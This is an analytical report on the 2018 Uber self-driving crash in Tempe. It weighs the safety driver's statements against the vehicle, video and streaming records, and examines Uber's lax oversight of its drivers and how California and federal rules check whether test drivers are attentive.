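Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" and that she had not seen her before the collision, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She told the NTSB that she had put her own phone in her purse before setting off and that her work phone was on the passenger seat. Moments before the crash, she said, she had been attending to a tablet on the centre of the dashboard, which showed the route and let drivers make notes about the car's behaviour.

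These statements were easier to check than a general claim to have been paying attention, because each described either a specific object's location or an action at a specific time.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB combined the vehicle's log with video from a camera facing the driver. The video times are approximate, so the order of the first two events in this table is uncertain.

| Seconds before impact | What the driver did | What the ADS did |
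|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console | |
| 5.6 | | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | | Reclassed her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 3.9 | | Classed her as a vehicle travelling in the next lane |
| 2.6 | | Classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held back braking for a second |
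| About 1 | Looked up at the road | |
| 0.2 | | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Began to steer left, at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | Braked | |

Whenever the ADS changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her until the second was over.

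The car spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the console for 34% of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car covers a third of a mile in that time.

In the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least 3 seconds, including one of 6.9 seconds. A driver monitoring system that met Euro NCAP's current limit for a single long look would have had to warn her at least once before the car hit Herzberg.

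### What each record can prove

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the driver | She put a phone at the bottom of the console before leaving the garage, and often looked that way | What was on the screen, and what she was thinking about |
| Tablet log | She did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes, and it did not ask her to | Whether she glanced at it |
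| Vehicle log | What the ADS detected, and when she steered and braked | What she saw |
| Streaming records | Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., covering the whole trip | Whether she was watching it |
| Forward-facing video | Where Herzberg walked | How soon a person in the car could have seen her |
| Visibility test at the site | A driver who was looking for a pedestrian could see one from far away | When an unprepared driver at 45 mph would have noticed her |

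The forward-facing video could have misled investigators in the driver's favour, because it makes the road look much darker than NTSB investigators found it when they visited at the same time of night. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which seems to support the claim that she appeared without warning. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the impact site. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so 637 feet is an upper limit on how far away the safety driver could have seen Herzberg.

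Records from an outside company can also be wrong. Hulu, the streaming service, first sent police another user's viewing data and corrected the mistake after police asked more questions, according to Gizmodo. Before relying on such records, an investigator should check that the account, device and clock are the right ones. Even correct records cannot show that anyone was watching, because a show produces the same data when it plays with nobody watching.

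The case that Vasquez was watching the show therefore depends on a combination of records. She placed a phone out of the camera's view, a show streamed throughout the trip, and she kept looking towards where the phone had been. Police also counted 204 downward looks over 11.8 miles and noted that she sometimes seemed to "smirk or laugh" while looking down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). But a funny message could produce the same expression, and the video can't show whether she was holding a second phone because her hands were out of the picture, as Courthouse News reported.

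The tablet log also recorded that, about 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. This counts in her favour, but responding to an alert is weak evidence that she would notice a danger the ADS had missed.

### Was she lying, mistaken or misread?

Claims Journal (2018) reported that the police findings refuted Vasquez's statement that she had not been using her devices. Her own lawyers later abandoned that statement, saying she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. Both phones were therefore in use according to either side, and neither was where she had told the NTSB it was.

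Her statement was false, and an honest mistake is unlikely. The German interview studies found that people forget wiping their noses, but a show that plays for 40 minutes is hard to forget, especially for someone whose employer forbids phones at the wheel. She also had an obvious reason to make the statement. Still, shock can disturb memory, and no record can prove that she intended to deceive.

Her claim about the tablet could more plausibly be a mistake. The log rules out any touch or note in the last 19 minutes, so she was not using it in the ordinary sense. But she had used it earlier in the trip, and people who describe a recent drive often report things that happened before the period they were asked about. She may also have glanced at the tablet without touching it. The video suggests that her last long look was not such a glance, because the NTSB traced it to the bottom of the console,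 below the tablet.

Vasquez may have been sincere when she said Herzberg "came out of nowhere." She looked up about a second before impact, so to her Herzberg did appear suddenly. The phrase describes her experience, and an investigator should not treat it as evidence of how visible Herzberg was.

The remaining dispute is about which phone she was looking at. Gizmodo quotes the police report as placing her gaze near her right knee, at the lower centre console. She would have looked in almost the same direction to see a work phone on that knee or a personal phone in the console, so the gaze data fit both accounts. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. That is the simpler explanation given the streaming records and the phone she put in the console, since a continuous show readily accounts for 23 looks in three minutes. A log of when messages appeared on the work phone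 would be a better test than her facial expressions, because it could be matched against the times she looked down.

If Vasquez was reading her employer's messages, as the defence said, and not watching television, Herzberg was in no less danger, because Vasquez was still looking away from the road. But the difference would affect how much of the blame belongs to Uber. A driver who watches television is ignoring her job, but she may believe she is doing it when she reads her employer's messages, even if that is against the rules.

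The criminal case did not settle the matter. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 and that she pleaded guilty to an undesignated felony on 28 July 2023. The offence was endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist reports that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge the company.

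Because Vasquez accepted a plea agreement, no jury had to decide which phone she was looking at. Her plea is good evidence that she accepted some criminal responsibility for the danger, but it doesn't establish that she was watching the show.

### A phone ban and a camera nobody watched

Uber had rules that a company might cite as evidence that its drivers were attentive. It banned phone use, covered the ban in the first week of training, and told drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the company's garage of a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait." The company also encouraged drivers to report their own violations and their colleagues'.

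Uber's disciplinary policy gave drivers a strong reason not to report themselves. The written policy made using a phone while operating a vehicle a critical violation, punishable by dismissal, so a driver who expected Uber to follow it had nothing to gain by confessing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine.

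Uber told the NTSB that managers checked random videos from the driver-facing cameras. But it could not document how often they did so, because it kept records only when a check found a violation. It also said that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, so most were not random.

Without a record of the checks that found no violation, nobody can tell from the 18 violations how common phone use was. If managers had checked 20 drivers, it was probably widespread, but if they had checked 2,000 randomly chosen shifts, it may have been rare, at least among drivers whose phones the camera could see.

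Vasquez had never been disciplined, and Uber gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. But the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed her footage. Without such review, a clean record does not help to distinguish an attentive driver from one who watches television every night.

Even light checking would have changed that. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Suppose a driver uses a phone on every one of 73 runs, and managers review one run in 100, chosen at random. The chance that they review at least one of hers is

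1 − 0.99⁷³ ≈ 0.52.

If they review none, the chance is zero, however good the camera is. The example is only an illustration, because the NTSB's published gaze figures cover the crash trip, not her earlier ones. Uber's recordings were valuable evidence after Herzberg died, but they could not confirm that any driver was attentive until someone watched them.

Drivers may also learn that nobody is watching. The camera would then deter them much less, as may have happened with the Google employees who slept in front of one.

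Uber had also removed the colleague in the passenger seat, the person most likely to notice a driver using a phone. It moved from two people in each car to one in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. The colleague had recorded events on a laptop. Uber said the new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road.

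The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining driver more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It probably also weakened the video checks, because most checks followed a report and a driver working alone had no colleague beside her to make one. Waymo found that second specialists are imperfect monitors, but a colleague would very likely have noticed a television show playing in the car.

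When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited each to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who is supposed to review the video. That review is the important difference from the old camera. The NTSB considered these changes a first step toward addressing the problem.

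### Who caused the crash?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency were contributing factors. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

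The NTSB based its case against the driver on what an attentive person could have done. It accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her, because the car was still coming out of a curve. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before impact. From there, according to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

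That estimate looks cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the roughly two seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. At the braking rate police measured, the car would have needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. That leaves 173 feet, which takes about 2.6 seconds to cover at 45 mph. If the brakes took full effect at once, the driver would have had that long to notice Herzberg, realize the car wasn't going to stop and begin braking.

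Police went further and called the crash "entirely avoidable". They calculated that Vasquez could have stopped 42.61 feet short of Herzberg, HuffPost reported. A calculation based on a hypothetical reaction can't be that precise. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would *likely* have had enough time is easier to defend.

In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors writer Marc Green argues that the NTSB drew the wrong conclusion from its own evidence. He says that people cannot keep watching a reliable system, that the NTSB knew this, and that Vasquez's lapse was therefore an inevitable result of the job Uber gave her. He suggests judging causes by who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash. Vasquez had a few seconds, while Uber had months to plan its tests. Yet Uber removed the second person and, by Green's account, ignored a concern that one of its engineers raised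 a few days before the crash.

Green also objects to the label "probable cause". He argues that safety agencies tend to apply it to whoever had the last chance to act, and treat earlier decisions as contributing factors. Readers then take it to mean blame, even though the NTSB says assigning blame is not its purpose. He adds that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg even if they had been watching the road.

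The Volvo experiments give the last point some support. Some drivers who were watching the road still hit the obstacle because they expected the car to deal with it, and after 73 runs Vasquez might have expected the same of her car. But most of the Volvo drivers avoided the obstacle, so the experiments also suggest that Herzberg would have had a much better chance if Vasquez had been watching the road.

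Other parts of Green's argument are weaker. He says that Vasquez could not have predicted a pedestrian so far from an intersection, but Uber used motorised dummies to train drivers for this, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. He says that she had reason to expect a timely alert from the car, but Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and intervene without one. He also attributes to the NTSB a remark that its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, made in a concurring statement.

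That statement is closer to Green's view than the official finding is. Landsberg called the crash predictable and blamed automation complacency for both the driver's behaviour and Uber's removal of the second person. He also pointed out that nobody was checking the cameras to see whether drivers obeyed the phone ban. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the drivers' job would be.

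The disagreement is partly about what "predictable" implies. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe and could have predicted that some would use their phones, since it had already caught 18 drivers doing so across the company. That makes its failure to check hard to excuse, but it doesn't mean any particular driver was bound to use a phone. Drivers can't help daydreaming sometimes, but starting a show is a choice, and the one streaming on Vasquez's account was already playing before she reached a public road. Green's argument would be much stronger if Vasquez had been looking ahead with her mind elsewhere.

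The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Without any action by the driver, its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

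The NTSB has good evidence for its finding that Vasquez's inattention led to the crash, and Green is right that Uber had more opportunities to prevent it. Both accept that she was looking away from the road and regard such lapses as a foreseeable risk of the job. So a company that relies on a safety driver has to check that the driver is watching the road, and cannot treat a rule against phones as evidence of this.

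## Checking what companies tell regulators and the public

Companies that test self-driving vehicles in California must vouch for their safety drivers' qualifications and report crashes and some takeovers, but they don't have to report how well the drivers watched the road. Federal crash reports add little information about this. Anyone checking a claim about supervision must therefore either use records that regulators collect mainly to judge the vehicles or persuade a regulator to require more.

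### California's rules for safety drivers

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must begin testing with a safety driver on board. For cars and other light vehicles, they generally need 50,000 miles of this testing before they can apply to test without a safety driver.

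The California DMV's testing rules, in its *Order to Adopt*, define a safety driver as someone in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the surroundings, supervise the vehicle and its automated driving system, and be able to take over immediately. An employee watching from the passenger seat would not qualify. The DMV spelled out these tasks during drafting to make companies' obligations clearer, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

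Another, looser provision allows a company to test a vehicle if the driver either "has situational awareness" of the vehicle and its surroundings or is actively monitoring the vehicle and can take over at once. A company might argue that a driver who had just glanced at a phone still knew what was around the car. Read with the definition, the rules clearly call for continuous supervision, but they provide no way to measure it.

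Before people can work as safety drivers, the company must certify that they have:

- held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone
- had no conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence in the past ten years
- completed the company's training programme.

The DMV can compare much of this with its own licence records, at least for drivers licensed in California. Training is harder to check. Companies send the DMV a course outline, which must cover the system's limitations, defensive driving and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Companies must also match the instruction to the driver's experience and the maturity of the software. The required topics do not include fatigue, phone use or automation complacency. Uber taught its phone ban in the first week of training, but even an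 outline that covered such topics would not show what drivers do on the road.

The DMV requires companies that use remote drivers, who can steer or brake a vehicle from elsewhere, to describe how they assess and reduce those drivers' fatigue, but it doesn't require this for safety drivers in ordinary cars. Safety drivers in heavy trucks must follow the usual limits on truck drivers' hours. Federal rules generally allow 11 hours of driving in a shift, but vigilance can fade within half an hour.

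Applicants must also describe their safety case. The DMV lists 14 elements, including safety management and incident response, but none is specifically about safety drivers' attention. It can choose to consult outside experts when reviewing the safety case. The DMV chose to accept a description of the evidence because the full evidence might be "highly technical and voluminous", so a company could describe its video checks without submitting any record of them.

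### What companies report

California companies file several kinds of report once testing begins. They must also file one of these, the crash report, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

| Report | When the company files it | What it shows about the safety driver | Video and sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Monthly | The driver took over because of a failure | The DMV may request data and footage from the 30 seconds before |
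| Hard braking by the ADS | Monthly | Nothing directly | No specific provision |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | Within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 if urgent | Nothing directly | The DMV may request vehicle data and recordings of the police stop |
| Crash | Within five days if serious, monthly for many lesser crashes | Whether the operator was in the vehicle or remote; the narrative may say more | The company must keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before for three years |

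None of California's own reports has a category for driver attention. The company writes all of them except the police notice, so any comment about the driver's attention would usually be the company's account.

### How inattention can improve the figures

The system-failure report replaces California's disengagement reports. The DMV says companies previously had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine takeovers, and that this "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the new rules, a company must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the ADS from driving reliably. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect.

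The change has some benefits. When every cautious takeover counted, companies had a reason to discourage drivers from making one. The DMV also requires companies to report a failure even if a simulation suggests it would have ended harmlessly, so they cannot leave out failures by assuming that pedestrians always get out of the way.

The company now decides which takeovers count as reportable. Suppose the automated driving system begins to pass a cyclist too closely and the driver steers away. One company might report degraded performance, while another might decide that the driver was just being cautious. Outsiders would see only the first company's takeover. The report gives the time, place and cause of each failure, but not how quickly the driver responded.

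A more serious problem is that companies report only the failures that drivers acted on. Suppose a car has 20 failures in 10,000 miles. An attentive driver takes over every time, and the company reports one failure per 500 miles. A less attentive driver misses five failures, and those five end harmlessly. The company then reports 15 failures, or one per 667 miles. The software is the same, but it seems to go a third further between failures. These figures matter because companies must submit a year of them, along with their mileage, when they apply to test without a driver.

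Police notices could reveal some of the unreported failures. Since July 2026, an officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the company. If a safety driver was on board, the notice suggests that the ADS made a mistake that the driver did not prevent. One notice doesn't prove that the driver was inattentive, since there may have been no time to act. Several notices to a company that reported few system failures would be a good reason to ask for video.

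The braking reports are more useful for checking what drivers say about the car. Companies must report sharp braking by the ADS on roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph, and say what object the system detected, if any. These reports could support or undermine complaints like those of the Zoox drivers, who said their cars braked for obstacles that weren't there. But the reports wouldn't cover braking on city streets with lower speed limits.

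### What footage California can obtain

Companies must keep "autonomous technology sensor data" for three years. This appears to mean data recorded by the ADS, so a company could comply without filming its drivers. A thirty-second record is also too short to show a driver's habits. Before the Tempe crash, it would have covered Vasquez's last look down, but only a sixth of the three minutes in which she looked down 23 times.

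The wording may also exclude crashes in which the driver switches the ADS off by grabbing the wheel just before impact, because it applies to a collision "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Federal crash reporting avoids this problem by covering any crash in which the ADS was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact.

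The DMV has wider powers to ask questions. It can send a company a preliminary notice after a credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform. It can also formally request information about an incident, including video, and the company must provide everything requested. If the company fails to respond, the DMV can suspend its testing permit.

A passenger's video could therefore start an inquiry. Members of the public may ride in California test vehicles as long as they aren't charged, and unlike a driver's colleagues, they don't risk their jobs by reporting the driver. If a passenger posted a video of a safety driver asleep, the DMV could ask the company for its own recording and for details of similar incidents.

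This power depends on the footage still existing, and the California DMV does not require companies to film safety drivers or keep routine video of them. Its requests also concern particular incidents, so they are a poor substitute for regular audits of randomly chosen shifts. Companies can redact confidential business information from the version available to the public if they justify doing so, so the DMV may know more about a driver than a journalist can find out.

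### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and expires three years after NHTSA issued it. It applies to the manufacturers and operators NHTSA has served with it, including developers of prototypes. They must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or, for vehicles with an ADS, leads to a tow. Lesser crashes involving an ADS go into a monthly report if, for example, the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

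A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit can be enough to start the reporting period, even if the company has not yet confirmed what happened. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The form collects little information about supervision. According to the data dictionary in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), one field identifies the type of driver or operator. Its "In-Vehicle (Commercial / Test)" category covers anyone in the vehicle who is responsible for any part of the driving and is not a consumer. It does not distinguish a safety driver behind the wheel from an employee in the passenger seat, who would be much slower to steer around a cyclist. Tesla put its safety monitors in the passenger seat when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025.

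The narrative is the obvious place to describe what the driver was doing, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep it and two other items confidential. A redaction in the public data means that the company has claimed confidentiality, but NHTSA may not have accepted the claim.

The five-day deadline also makes the narrative less reliable, because a company may have little more than the driver's own account by then. In Tempe, that account was false. Companies must update their reports as they learn more, so readers should check whether later versions change the description of the driver. If a company has had the cabin video for months and still reports only that the driver "was monitoring the road", readers should ask whether anyone has watched the video.

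NHTSA warns that the crash reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that several may describe the same crash. A company with better access to crash data may report more crashes. The public totals don't account for how far each company drives, so they can't show which company supervises its tests best. Even an accurate crash rate would depend mostly on the software, the roads and other people's driving, and only partly on the safety drivers' attention.

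### When a report leaves out what the video shows

A 2023 case shows why access to footage matters even when a company has filed a report. In San Francisco, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the US Justice Department.

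Cruise and the DMV disagreed about whether the company had shown officials the whole video. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm found that Cruise had intended to rely on the video to show officials what happened, but that internet problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the findings embarrassed the company, which makes them more credible.

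The car had no safety driver, so the case is not evidence about human supervision. But a company could just as easily leave a driver's phone use out of a report. Regulators should obtain a copy of the original video file, with its timestamps, instead of watching the video in a meeting.

Public findings on whether safety drivers were attentive are rare, and enforcement often concerns the vehicles' driving instead. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's automated vehicles from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The new rules also let the DMV require a safety driver as a condition of further testing. Without some check on the driver's attention, that requirement would not ensure that anyone was watching the road.

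### What the NTSB asked for after Tempe

The NTSB wanted regulators to examine companies' plans before a crash. In its report on Tempe, it made these recommendations:

- NHTSA should require companies that test an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and should evaluate whether their safeguards include adequate monitoring of the driver.
- Arizona should require an application that explains how the company will manage crash risk and driver inattention, and have independent experts evaluate it.
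- The association that represents state motor vehicle agencies should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish putting a safety management system in place, meaning an organised way of finding and reducing risks.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not meet the first recommendation, because companies report only after something has gone wrong. The agency also proposed an oversight programme called AV STEP but withdrew it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The programme was voluntary, so companies with poor supervision could have stayed out of it.

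In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) adds that NHTSA had begun updating its guidance for the first time since 2017, and that the topics included safety management. A mandatory system could make companies look for driver inattention and record what they did about it. That would depend on the details, since a company could have a thorough system for software faults and a weak one for drivers.

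California's application is closer to what the NTSB wanted from Arizona. The DMV reviews a safety case before issuing a permit and can bring in experts. The DMV could meet the NTSB's recommendation more fully by requiring a plan for safety drivers' inattention, as it already does for remote drivers' fatigue, and by asking for results as well as procedures.

### Voluntary guidance and the British approach

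Companies can also cite industry guidance, such as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's advice on two-person crews and regular breaks. SAE International publishes J3018, safety guidance for testing prototype vehicles on public roads. BSI, Britain's national standards body, publishes PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in automated vehicle trials.

All three are voluntary, and a company can say it follows one without any outside check. Some recommendations are easy to verify, such as driver breaks, which appear on a roster, but only footage or a test can show whether supervision worked. A reader should ask which edition the company used, which recommendations it left out, and who assessed it and how. An assessor can confirm what the company intended to teach by reading the training manual, but video from randomly chosen shifts gives evidence of how drivers behaved.

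Britain relies heavily on guidance for trials with a safety driver. Under the government's code of practice, first published in 2015, companies do not need a special permit, but they must obey the ordinary law on driving, insurance and roadworthiness. The code recommends that test vehicles carry a recorder that can show whether a person or the system was in control, and that companies give the data to the authorities on request. In a crash like the one in Tempe, such a recorder would show who was steering, but not whether the driver was looking at the road.

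California's permits give its regulator more leverage over a company that refuses to cooperate. British law places more responsibility on the individual driver, which can discourage drivers from admitting lapses, as it may have in China. Neither approach ensures that anyone outside the company regularly checks whether safety drivers are attentive.

### Checking a statement by Uber

An auditor could check four parts of Uber's statement about the safeguards it introduced when it resumed testing in December 2018. Each part needs a different record, and Uber or its suppliers would have held nearly all of those records.

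| What Uber said | Record that would confirm it | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people were in each car | Cabin video from randomly chosen drives, matched to the vehicle log | Uber |
| Nobody spent more than four hours a shift in the driver's seat | Driver sign-ins, checked against the video | Uber |
| The camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away | The time limit, alert log and periods when the camera was blocked or off | Uber and the camera supplier |
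| A supervisor reviewed the video | A dated entry for every alert, including false ones | Uber |

The vehicle log is the best place to start, because it should list every drive, including those with no video. An auditor would pick drives at random and count the people in each car. To check the four-hour limit, the auditor would add up each person's stints. Someone who drove from 8:00 to 10:30 and from 13:00 to 15:00 would have exceeded the limit by half an hour, even though each stint was under four hours.

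The auditor would then compare the number of alerts with the number of reviews. If the camera had sent 500 alerts and supervisors had recorded 200 reviews, they would have checked 40% of the alerts. Asking only for confirmed violations would hide the share checked, as it did with Uber's earlier spot checks.

All four parts could be true even if drivers still missed hazards. Uber described its precautions but did not claim that its drivers watched the road for any particular share of the time. To estimate that share, the auditor would need to review random clips from footage that had triggered no alert. Planned faults would be a better test of whether drivers took over in time.

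An outsider would have struggled to do any of this. California's current rules would let the DMV request such records after an incident, but don't require companies to keep them. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in 2021, so anyone checking the statement today would first have to find out which company has the records, if they still exist.
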